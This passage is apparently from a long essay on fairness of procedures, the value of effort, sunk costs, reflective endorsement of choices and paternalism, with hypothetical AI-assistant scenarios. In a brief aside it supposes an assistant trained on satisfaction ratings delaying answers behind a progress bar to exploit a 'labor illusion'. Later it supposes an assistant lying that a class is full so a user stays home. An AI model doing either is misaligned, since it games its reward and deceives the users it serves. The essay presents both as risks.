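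Some procedural preferences seem to rest on a false belief. *An Illusion of Unfairness in Random Coin Flips* (Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert, 2025) reports 11 studies in which 5,925 Americans competed with another participant over the result of a physical or virtual coin flip. One of the two called heads or tails and flipped the coin. Both winners and losers thought the process was less fair when the winner had flipped. In that case, winners also felt guiltier, and losers were less pleased with their result and liked their opponent less.

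Each player had the same chance no matter who flipped. Furrer and colleagues found evidence that people partly believed the flipper could influence the result. That is a factual mistake, like believing that finishing a course will win back the fee. The wish for equal chances may be sincere, but giving the losers a turn at flipping would not make the chances more equal.

Furrer and colleagues also found that people considered it an unfair advantage to carry out the procedure. This is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because someone could know that flipping the coin themselves doesn't change the odds and still want an equal part in the procedure. Similarly, many people would be angry to lose their vote, even though a single vote almost never decides an election.

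An assistant could separate the two by asking, "Would you still mind if you were certain that your chances were the same?" Someone who says no was worried about the odds, and the assistant can explain them. The answer may not be reliable, though. Furrer and colleagues found the illusion quick, intuitive and hard to correct, so a person can accept the explanation and still feel cheated.

It may be easier to change the procedure. One person could call while the other flips, or someone with no stake in the result could do both. In these studies the same person always called and flipped, so we don't know whether separating the two jobs would remove the feeling of unfairness. But the change takes almost no effort and leaves each person's chances the same, so an assistant can suggest it whether or not caring about the procedure is a mistake.

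### When the user isn't the one who loses

If an assistant wrongly persuades the person on the evening course to quit, that person bears the loss. But mistakes about procedure can hurt someone who never spoke to the assistant. Suppose a manager wants to draw lots to decide which of two employees gets Christmas off, and an assistant convinces her that choosing one herself would be quicker. The employee she passes over has lost a fair chance at the day off.

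The philosopher John Broome explains what is wrong with this in terms of claims. Someone has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, perhaps because they need it or deserve it. Two patients who need the same kidney, and have waited equally long, both have a claim to it, but only one can have it. If a lottery decides, the patient who loses has at least had a chance at the kidney, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim. If one patient's claim were twice as strong as the other's, Broome would weight the lottery to give that patient a two in three chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies this theory to decisions that rely on machine learning predictions.

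Claims matter for shift rotas too. Suppose a care home manager asks an assistant to plan shifts for 12 staff. Its rota covers every shift with less overtime than before. Two of the staff, Ana and Ben, want Sundays off and have equally good reasons. Ben lives slightly closer, so the assistant schedules him for each of the next ten Sundays. If it had drawn lots each week, he could have expected to work about five, with almost no loss of efficiency.

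Nobody consulted the staff, and they complain. The manager thinks the complaint is irrational, because most of them would have got the same shifts anyway. Some may overestimate how much difference their views would have made. But Frey and colleagues argue that people also learn where they stand in a group from being consulted, and staff can reasonably care about that even when the rota stays the same. Ben also claims an equal chance of a free Sunday. That claim doesn't depend on how he feels about the procedure, so showing that he was confused about the value of consultation wouldn't answer it.

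The assistant should therefore tell the manager that the efficient rota leaves something out. It could offer to collect requests and objections before the rota is final, and to draw lots where claims are equal. If each person spends ten minutes on this, it takes two hours of staff time, which the manager can weigh against the benefits. She shouldn't ask for comments she has already decided to ignore, since that would mislead the staff about whether they had a say. If someone calls in sick an hour before a night shift, the assistant should find cover first and hear objections afterwards.

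Fairness to third parties can also be a reason to resist what a user wants. Suppose the manager draws lots for Christmas, Ben loses to Ana, and Ben asks his own assistant to help him demand another draw. The assistant should check whether the first draw was fair. If it was, the assistant should tell him that a second draw would cut Ana's overall chance to 1/4. If his complaint is that Ana pulled the slip out of the hat, the assistant can explain that this didn't affect his chances and suggest that somebody else pull the slip next year.

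## Is valuing effort a mistake?

Someone who wants to flip the coin themselves may want a part in what happens. Many people feel the same about things they make, and would refuse to swap a shelf they built for an identical one from a shop. The bygones principle implies that they should be indifferent between the two shelves.

People value effort for several reasons. They treat it as a clue to quality, they care about having made something themselves, and they admire people who work hard. If effort misleads someone about quality, an assistant can often correct their judgment with better evidence. It is much less clear what would count as correcting someone's fondness for a shelf they built.

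### Effort as a clue to quality

People often find it hard to tell how good something is, so they consider how much work went into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues named this the effort heuristic in 2004. In one experiment, they told some people that a poem had taken four hours to write and others that it had taken 18. In another, they asked people to compare two paintings and varied which one they said had taken longer. In both, people thought more highly of a work if they believed it had taken longer.

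The effect now looks less reliable. A 2023 study by Ziano and colleagues, listed in FORRT's replication database under *The effort heuristic*, reproduced the result for the paintings but not for the poem. They then revised the poem experiment and got mixed results. People may notice effort more when they can compare two works, as they could with the paintings.

Using effort as a clue to quality isn't a mistake in itself. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that books and paintings usually turn out better when their creators spend longer on them, though inspiration sometimes produces excellent work quickly. Effort stops being a useful clue once there is better evidence. Suppose someone prefers the contract translation that took longer, and a lawyer then finds that the quicker one is more accurate. If the person only wanted accuracy, they should change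 their mind. An assistant can point this out without deciding whether effort has any value of its own.

A system can also exploit this clue. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* describes a "labor illusion", in which people value a result more when they think more labour went into it, whatever its quality. An assistant that learned from satisfaction ratings might therefore learn to delay its answers behind a progress bar, which would make users happier with the answers without improving them.

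### Valuing what you made or suffered for

People also come to like things more after going through something unpleasant to get them, an effect psychologists call effort justification. *Work More, Then Feel More* cites the classic 1959 demonstration by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills. Female students volunteered for a discussion group about sex, and some first had to read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter. All then listened to a deliberately dull discussion. Those who had gone through the embarrassing initiation rated it more highly.

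The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to admit they embarrassed themselves for nothing, so they persuade themselves that the group is interesting. If so, their belief about the group is false, and an assistant could correct it on either reading. For instance, before they sign up for another term, it could remind them how bored they were.

The IKEA effect is harder to dismiss. Norton and colleagues found that people who had assembled a plain black storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while people who had inspected a ready-made one bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had folded paper frogs and cranes bid about 23 cents for their own, while other people bid about 5 cents for the same ones. The people who had folded them also expected others to share their high opinion.

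The effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built or stopped halfway through assembling a box, so work alone didn't produce it. Effort justification can't easily explain this, because someone who has built half a box has also put in work they might want to justify. The result fits better with the idea that people value having made something.

The folders were wrong about what strangers thought of their frogs, and an assistant helping a folder sell one should say so. But the folder could accept that nobody else wants the frog and still want to keep it.

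### Before and after the work

People avoid effort, but they also climb mountains and run ultramarathons. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) call this the effort paradox. They argue that people value effort itself as well as what it produces, and that people whose effort is consistently rewarded may learn to value effort in general.

The answer may depend partly on whether the effort is still to come or already done. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, asked 91 people in Poland to choose between a mug worth 15 złoty (about 4 dollars) and various sums of money. Some people could get the mug by climbing between 45 and 270 stairs. Others were told that they already owned it because they had climbed that many. In one version, everything was hypothetical. In the other, participants first climbed 270 steps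 on a machine, without knowing why, and then made choices about a real mug and real money.

In the version with a real mug, people chose it less often the more stairs they still had to climb for it, but kept it more often the more stairs they had supposedly climbed already. The second trend was only just statistically reliable, and it was slightly reversed in the imaginary version. Everyone in the real version had climbed the same 270 steps, and only the number of stairs that the researchers attributed to the mug varied, so the second trend wasn't a response to different amounts of work.

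Marcowski and colleagues describe these choices with an equation that gives effort a benefit and a cost:

$$V = x\left[1 + \omega\,\delta_1 E^{\gamma_1} - (1-\omega)\,\delta_2 E^{\gamma_2}\right].$$

$x$ is what the mug would be worth without any effort, $E$ is the effort as a share of the maximum, and $\omega$ is the weight on the benefit. The δs set how strong the benefit and the cost are, and the γs set how quickly each grows with effort. Suppose both δs are 2, the benefit grows in proportion to effort ($\gamma_1 = 1$), and the cost grows with the square of effort ($\gamma_2 = 2$). If $\omega$ is 0.5, a mug worth 15 without effort is worth 18.75 with half the climb and 15 again with all of it. If $\omega$ is 0.6, the same mug is worth 21 with the full climb. Marcowski and colleagues estimated that $\omega$ was about 0.11 higher when people looked back than ahead.

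It makes sense to stop subtracting the effort of the climb once it is over. That would bring the mug back up to 15, but not to 21. The extra 6 is the history-dependent part, and as with the λ for sunk costs, the equation doesn't show whether it is an error or a value.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Among those looking back, 16% valued the mug steadily more as effort increased, 25% valued it steadily less, and the rest valued it more over some increases in effort and less over others. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, with 3,323 participants, similarly found that some people consistently get more meaning from effort than others. Who benefits may also matter. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* found that earlier effort made people value a large reward more when it was for themselves, but less when it was for someone else.

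A preference learner could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on when it collected its data. A system that planned walking holidays and learned only from bookings might remove the steep sections. If it learned only from reviews written afterwards, it might propose routes that hardly anyone would book. It would also matter whether the system asked about enjoyment or meaning. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) found that people consider effortful pastimes more meaningful but less enjoyable.

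### Admiring people who work hard

*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) found in eight studies with 5,502 participants that people see those who exert more effort as more moral. The studies covered paid work, fitness and charity fundraising.

Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated one of these studies with 682 people in Germany and Mexico. Participants read about Justin and Mark, who make the same widgets in the same factory. Both work as fast as they can, and each produces $23.04 worth of good widgets an hour. Justin finds the work easy and Mark finds it hard. Participants rated them on seven-point scales:

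| | Mark (hard work) | Justin (easy work) |
|---|---|---|
| Core goodness, such as honesty | 5.23 | 4.95 |
| Commitment, such as dedication | 5.72 | 5.48 |
| Warmth | 4.69 | 4.43 |
| Competence | 5.23 | 6.12 |

Participants saw no significant difference in the quality of the two men's widgets, so they weren't using effort as a clue to quality. Germans suggested about the same pay for both men, and Mexicans suggested slightly more for Justin. Most of the differences in moral ratings were smaller than in the original study.

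Some of this admiration may be a sensible prediction of how Mark will behave. He keeps going at a job he finds hard, so he might also keep going when a colleague needs him. Justin might do the same, but he hasn't had to at work. It is harder to see why Mark's struggle should make him more honest. Tissot and Roth also cite research by Berry and Lucas in which people's admiration levelled off when someone went to excessive lengths, such as returning three days in a row to the place where they had found a lost wallet.

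An assistant that notices that a manager admires Mark shouldn't conclude that the manager wants widgets to be hard to make. If a better tool would make Mark's job easy, the assistant should suggest it, though Mark may worry that using it will make him look lazy.

### Is difficulty worth anything?

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford makes the stronger claim that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently leads to some result. Difficult things require effort, which exercises the will, and she thinks exercising characteristic human capacities, such as the will and reason, is good in itself. The result doesn't need to be valuable, so climbing a mountain can be a great achievement even if reaching the top is of no use to anyone.

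*Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) contrasts a hiker who climbs to a summit with people who take the chairlift. They all see the same view, but only the hiker has climbed the mountain. If Bradford is right, the hiker has something the others lack, even if they all later forget how they got there.

Pointless effort is a difficult case for this view. Suppose someone spends a day digging a hole with a teaspoon and filling it in again. This takes a lot of will, so Bradford's account seems to give it some value. People might even agree with her while digging. Zohar and colleagues report experiments by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025) in which people saw more purpose in objectively meaningless tasks when the tasks took more effort. But the diggers could be mistaken. If people use effort as a clue to quality, they may also use it as a clue to purpose, even in a task that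 has none.

The same research suggests that meaning rises with effort up to a point and then falls. Difficulty could still be valuable in itself, and exhausted people may just fail to appreciate what they are doing. A defender of Bradford's view could add that the digger uses very little reason or skill, so the day is a much poorer achievement than a day spent on a hard piano piece. That is plausible, but it implies that difficulty alone isn't worth much.

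Winkielman and Jasko (2026), in *The Value of Effort in Actions and Thoughts*, propose that people value effort to the extent that it helps them towards a goal and matches what the goal requires. This explains why digging with a teaspoon seems silly when there is a spade nearby. It can also explain why the hiker values the effort of climbing, since their goal was to climb the mountain and not merely to be at the top. But the digger could say that their goal was to dig a hole with a teaspoon, much as Herb could describe his odd feelings about Fiat shares as a real concern. The hiker can say what is good about climbing, such as testing their stamina and finding their own way, while the digger may have nothing similar to say about using a teaspoon.

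Suppose two people learn to play the same piece equally well, one in 20 hours and the other in 200. On Bradford's view, difficulty depends on the person doing the task, so the slower learner may have achieved more. Many of us would congratulate the slower learner more warmly. But if more difficulty were always better, the quick learner's talent would be bad luck, and a teacher who halved the time pupils needed to learn a piece would be harming them.

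Most pupils would be grateful to be saved the effort, because they could use the time to learn a harder piece. People have limited effort, and they can value making it without wanting every task to take as much as possible. Saving pupils effort takes little from them if they would rather put it into something else, but it takes more if this was the piece they wanted to struggle with.

### Work that an AI made or helped with

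AI can produce good work with almost no human effort, which makes it easier to test what people value. Raj, Berg and Seamans's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped a human author. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that some of the samples were award-winning stories by humans, and that describing the AI as the author's tool didn't reduce the drop.

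Raj, Berg and Seamans also asked how much effort seemed to have gone into the writing, but how authentic it seemed best explained the lower ratings. So people may care less about how hard someone worked than about whether the words express something a person wanted to say. This kind of analysis can't settle the matter, because people who dislike a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic.

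Whether it is a mistake to rate writing lower because AI wrote it depends partly on what the writing is for. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told half of them that a marketing professional had written the slogans and told the other half that AI software had. People found the same slogans less creative and less persuasive with the AI label. The slogans are meant to get people to drink more water, so judging them less persuasive because of who wrote them is probably a mistake, unless the public will see the label too. A love letter is different, because the person who receives it wants to know that someone meant it.

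Participants were also invited to suggest a slogan of their own. About 26% accepted, and the AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, mainly because of the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues mention a study by Abel and Johnson in which AI labels instead increased people's effort on a later task, but that task was to continue with some reading, not to volunteer an idea. If Nikolova and colleagues' result holds for people who work directly with an AI, an assistant that shows its own ideas first may discourage users from offering theirs.

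People seem to value their own writing for more than its quality. Zohar and colleagues report that people asked for as much money for their own mediocre prose as for more polished prose written with ChatGPT's help, and found their own prose more meaningful. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports that using AI reduces people's love for their own creative work, and considers whether this could simply be because AI saves effort. Someone who spends a week refining their instructions to an AI has worked hard, so they should love the result if they value effort, but not if they wanted to write the words themselves.

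### Wanting to have done it

Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a speech for their sister's wedding. The assistant could write a good one in seconds, which may be what they need if they just want the guests to enjoy it. But if they want to have written the speech themselves, the assistant can't give them that by writing it for them.

The assistant can write a full draft of the speech at any time, but the person can't easily forget one they have read. So if the request is unclear, the assistant should first ask, "Do you want a draft, or help writing your own?" If they want to write their own, it could ask for stories about their sister, say which would make the best opening, and later point out where the speech drags. It could also handle jobs they don't care about, such as timing the speech and printing it in large type.

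Too little help could also leave users without what they want. Norton and colleagues' participants didn't value a box more highly when they had only half built it, and someone who has only three abandoned openings the night before the wedding still has no speech. At that point the assistant should offer more help, perhaps by joining their best paragraphs together. If they ask for a complete draft, it should write one.

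Zohar and colleagues suggest that machines like washing machines remove tedious work, while AI can also remove the struggle that teaches people and gives their work meaning. They think younger people have more to lose from this than people who already have the skills. That is a good reason for a tutor not to write a student's essay. It is a weaker reason to make an adult struggle over a speech when they aren't being trained to write speeches and may not want to learn. Work that most people find tedious can also matter to someone. A person might want to write 80 place cards by hand but be glad to have an AI write the speech.

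If the person asks afterwards whether the speech is really theirs, the assistant should say which parts came from them. If the assistant wrote most of it, telling them it is "all you" would flatter them but give them a false belief about the thing they cared about.

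## What people endorse when they reconsider

Someone who is proud of a wedding speech may feel differently once they learn that an assistant wrote most of it. If so, they have judged their earlier pride by their own standards, not someone else's. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, which the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010. Researchers show people their choices, explain which principle of rational choice those choices break, and let them choose again. A choice counts as irrational by a person's own standards if they change it after the explanation, but not if they understand the analysis and keep it.

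For the evening course, an assistant could explain that the 90 cannot be recovered either way and that a raffle winner would quit. If the person then wants to quit and regrets having thought otherwise, Gilboa's criterion suggests the original preference was a mistake. If they still want to finish, they have endorsed the preference on reflection.

Most experiments that apply this criterion are about gambles, not about any of the four preferences. Economists have precise rules for gambles and know which gambles lead people to break those rules. These experiments can show how well reconsidering works as a test, but not what someone on a dull course would decide.

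### Letting a rule choose for you

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Six of the rules were axioms, the basic principles of standard decision theory. One was transitivity, which chooses A over C for you if you choose A over B and B over C. Another six were the opposites of the axioms, so the opposite of transitivity would choose C over A. Six more were meaningless. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose a gamble for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. On average, about 85% accepted an axiom and about 10% accepted its opposite.

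Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. Accepting an axiom didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, but the difference was not reliable.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. Participants could change their gambles, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

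| Response to the conflict | Axioms (468 conflicts) | Opposites (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between a choice they had made and an axiom, they usually changed the choice to fit the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes, though they don't claim this for axiom violations in general.

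The averages hide large differences between axioms. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People were reliably more likely to change their gambles to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two of the six: transitivity and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change your choice between the first two.

Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about third options on 451 new participants online. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real but small. While 78% of participants accepted the rule, 51% accepted its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unappealing. Many of these people may not have understood what they were accepting.

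### A similar experiment with the opposite result

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the axioms look too attractive. One of their own choices shows why someone might break an axiom on purpose. A computer draws a number that determines which column pays out:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
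| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and B only a 38% chance. An axiom called dominance therefore requires people to choose A. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret might choose B while understanding that A has better odds.

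Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people, mainly students, in Bonn. They called a violation a mistake if the person later changed their gambles to fit the axiom and accepted it at the end. They called it intentional if the person still broke the axiom at the end and declined it. Of the violations in these two categories, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

They also classified the participants. More than half had no clear pattern. Of the rest, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake, and 52% intentionally rejected at least one. This last group made up only about 23% of all participants.

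Average acceptance was 61%, and it ranged from about 40% to 83% across the axioms. Several changes to the design could explain why these results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite and meaningless rules, which may have made the axioms look sensible by comparison in the earlier study. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", and they didn't tell people that their choices were inconsistent. People also reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, including those that followed it.

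Two further changes were to display the gambles in a way that made possible regrets visible, and to count people who had declined an axiom at the start. Herweg and colleagues tested the effect of each. This table gives the share of clear violations that were intentional:

| Axiom | Everyone | Only people who accepted the axiom at first | Simpler display, 112 other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% | No violations |
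| Transitivity | 73% | 43% | 83% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% | 87% |

Consistency requires people to treat gambles alike if they have the same prizes and chances, however the columns are arranged. Branch independence requires them to ignore a prize that both gambles pay with the same probability, as with the 66 tickets in the earlier puzzle about a guaranteed $2,400. The display made little difference for the three axioms that people still broke. For every axiom, excluding people who had at first declined it lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points.

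There is a good case for counting those people, since someone who declines a rule, breaks it and declines it again may well reject it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people can agree with a rule and still prefer to choose for themselves, because they expect to follow it anyway. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the rule at the start, and some of these people may have just left their answers unchanged. The other 29% are more convincing evidence of rejection, because those people accepted the rule and then dropped it after seeing what it required.

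Herweg and colleagues also describe experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people an argument against the choice they had just made and then let them choose again. Many people kept choices that broke an axiom. Bayle and colleagues consider two explanations for results like these. People may reject the axiom, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. Only people who reject the axiom have endorsed their choices in Gilboa's sense.

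### Comparing two of your own choices

People can also reconsider without learning an abstract rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in different forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same overall chances. If a student chose differently between forms, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough for that to make sense. Students could change either choice, both or neither.

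Students changed their choices to match in 46% of these cases. Benjamin and colleagues also asked about pairs of choices that already matched, and students changed only 1.9% of those. This shows that the question alone doesn't make people change their answers at random. The result doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, because a student whose choices already match has no inconsistency to fix.

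Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% at the end. If reconsidering helps people find stable preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should agree more than their first choices did. The final choices agreed 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% for first choices.

One rule was an exception, and it is the closest of them to the subject of history-dependent preferences. Students decided which investments they would choose at age 50. In one version, this was part of a plan in which they had turned down a safe investment at 35. In the other, they faced the same options at 50 without having made that earlier choice. Students chose inconsistently in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, while the rate for every other rule of this kind fell to 11%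 or less. (Benjamin and colleagues' introduction names a neighbouring rule as the exception, about whether people know what led to a decision, but their detailed figures are for this one.)

Some people may therefore care about an option they turned down earlier, even after reflection. But the evidence is weak. The investments were imaginary, and the rate started below average, which left less to correct. Benjamin and colleagues also tested a theory that people become bolder after turning down the safe investment, but found that about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

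The students' reasons for changing their choices are also hard to interpret. About 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms. But a student whose wants changed hasn't admitted a mistake. The first choice may have been right for that student at the time, as Kanwal and Tran would expect if asking people for a preference can change it.

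### Three ways a decision can go wrong

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines a choice as improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. This question is broader than whether the person would revise the choice. The paper distinguishes three failures that can lead to improvable choices.

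A characterisation failure is a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences, as when someone believes finishing the course will win back the 90. An optimisation failure means not picking the best option by one's own criteria, as when someone understands the situation but never seriously considers quitting. A judgement failure means using the wrong criteria, such as giving waste more weight than it really has among one's aims.

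Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove a judgement failure. Suppose we think people who drink a lot of soda care too little about their health. We might show that they are wrong about the risks or forget them when they shop, but those are characterisation failures. If they know all the consequences and still think the soda is worth it, we can't refute them by repeating facts they already accept. Similarly, an assistant can show that someone has misread the refund terms, but not that a fully informed person minds waste too much.

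Researchers can still look for the other two failures, and Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of doing so in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical task, people chose between 14 dollars for certain and a 50% chance of 30 dollars, which is worth 15 on average. In half the tasks, the certain sum was a dollar below the gamble's average value, and in the other half it was a dollar above. Someone who cared only about averages would take the certain sum half the time, but people took it about three quarters of the time. The three methods disagree about whether this caution is an error:

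| Method | Sign of a possible error | Verdict on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for misunderstanding | The person gives wrong answers about the options | Not an error |
| Asking about confidence | The person feels unsure of their choice | Lack of caution is the error |
| Matching patterns | People behave the same way in tasks with a right answer | An error |

To check whether people understood the options, Bernheim and colleagues asked them to fill in the chances and payments for each one. People who did this correctly took the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution.

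However, people who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the certain sum only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for everyone else. Anyone who discarded those low-confidence choices as errors would conclude that people really want to be even more cautious than they usually are.

For the third method, Bernheim and colleagues removed the risk by making every ticket in a bag pay the same amount. People had to calculate that amount, for example by working out half of 30, and the larger sum was always the right answer. They still chose the option that needed no calculation 64% of the time, although it was right only about half the time. On this method, caution about real gambles looks like the same kind of error.

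The methods conflict partly because low confidence and matching patterns have causes other than bad decisions. People often reported low confidence because they couldn't know how a gamble would turn out or because they liked both options about equally, and neither is a sign of a bad decision. Some people thought they were still gambling in the tasks without risk. When Bernheim and colleagues looked at people who had understood the tasks, most of the matching disappeared. Checking for misunderstanding was more reliable, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in the tasks without risk.

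Bernheim and colleagues worry most about false positives, in which a method flags a sound choice as improvable. Researchers use these methods to decide which choices to discard before working out what someone wants. If one method misses an error, another may catch it, but a false positive leads researchers to discard real evidence of what the person values. It may also give someone a reason to overrule a choice that needed no correction.

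An assistant can make the same errors with sunk costs. If it asks how sure someone is about finishing a course, they might say "about 40%" because they don't know whether the later classes will improve. Some people may also have kept the worse lottery in Ronayne and colleagues' experiment out of confusion but finish dull courses because they hate waste, so an assistant could be wrong to treat both choices as the same mistake.

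### What happens after a lesson on sunk costs

Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025), in *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, tested one of the four preferences directly. They analysed answers from 256 students on an introductory economics course in Texas. The students answered eight questions about imaginary situations on the first day of class, and again about halfway through the semester, immediately after a lesson on sunk costs. The 10-to-12-minute lesson used the songs "Let It Go" and "Closing Time" and included a discussion about whether to walk out of a bad film.

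Each question had six possible answers, scored from 0 for abandoning the earlier investment to 5 for sticking with it. The average total fell from 10.46 to 8.89 out of 40, a drop of about 15%, or about a fifth of a point per question. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer found no statistically significant change among students taking their first economics course.

The study had no comparison group of students who skipped the lesson, so half a semester of other economics teaching could account for some of the drop. We also don't know how long the drop lasted. Only 113 students answered a third survey at the end of the semester, and Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer left that survey out of their analysis because they considered it unreliable.

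Even if the lesson caused the whole drop, the drop doesn't show that students endorsed the textbook answer. They had just heard that sunk costs shouldn't affect decisions. A student who found the argument convincing would score lower, but so would one who had merely learned which answer economists prefer. Students received credit whatever they answered, so they had less reason to please the instructor, but they may still have wanted to sound rational.

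The scoring has a similar problem at the other end. In one question, you have spent hours on a wedding toast about learning to drive, then realise you could finish sooner by starting again with a funnier story. It is hard to see why anyone would carry on with the first toast. In another, you regret starting a relationship but have been together for many months. A student who would stay in the relationship gets the same 5 points as one who would stick with the toast, although the first may have thought about the lesson and decided that shared history matters in a relationship.

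To apply Gilboa's criterion, the instructor would have had to show students their earlier answers and ask which they now regretted. Some would presumably regret their answer about the toast but defend their answer about the relationship.

Nobody in these experiments was asked to reconsider their attachment to something they owned, their objection to a rigged draw or their fondness for something they built. Two experiments from earlier sections come fairly close. Plott and Zeiler used practice rounds to teach people how to state a price, but didn't ask them whether owning a mug is a reason to value it. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, the students who chose to keep the option of revising seemed to approve of their own rule, but nobody had told them how it affected the families' overall chances.

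Benjamin and colleagues' format would suit all four preferences. A researcher could show someone that they would sell a mug for no less than 7 but would choose any sum above 3 over getting the same mug, and ask whether the difference makes sense. People who want the two values to match could lower the 7 or raise the 3. Someone who wants to treat the paid course and the raffle prize alike might decide to finish both. People who want to be consistent therefore won't necessarily give the answer economists expect.

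### Agreeing with the principle and keeping the choice

Gilboa's criterion works best if people change their minds because of the analysis, but they may also respond to the person presenting it. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment didn't accept everything they saw, as their responses to the opposite rules show, but they could still recognise the sensible rules as the ones an experimenter would approve of. Offering reasons on both sides doesn't fully solve this, since one argument may be better written. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky offered both sides. In one problem, participants rated the argument against an axiom as more convincing, yet most made choices that followed the axiom.

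The people who revise their choices may not be the ones who reflect most carefully. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck used puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. People who scored below average on the puzzles changed their gambles to fit an axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their gambles in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. People also took less time to change their gambles (28 seconds) than to drop the axiom (41 seconds). Those who changed their gambles may have felt strongly about the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or they may have deferred to it.

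The hardest cases for Gilboa's criterion are the 37% of conflicts in which people kept both the axiom and the gambles that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that tiredness explains some of them. In a version where people had to pay 1 dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first chance to revise and 65% at the last. But people can also accept a principle as a good general guide and still make an exception.

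The person on the course might react in the same way and tell the assistant, "You're right, the money's gone, but I still want to go." They could mean that sunk costs usually shouldn't count but they care about finishing this course, that they would like to stop caring about the money and can't, or that they don't want to think about it tonight. The assistant could ask, "Do you wish the money didn't bother you?" If they say yes, they still have the preference but don't endorse it, whereas if they say no, they have heard the argument and stand by what they want. If they would rather not discuss it, the assistant has learned only that they still want to go to the class on Tuesday.

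## The risks of paternalism

Suppose the person on the evening course says they know the money is gone and still want to go on Tuesday. The assistant thinks they would be happier at home, so it tells them the class is full. This is paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them. Lying counts as interference, as does withholding information the person has a right to. Mentioning that the money is gone is not interference, because it leaves them just as free to decide.

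### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him because we don't speak his language, a soft paternalist would hold him back until we find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, the soft paternalist lets him go, because soft paternalism deals only with ignorance and impaired judgement. A hard paternalist may still stop him, overriding his informed choice.

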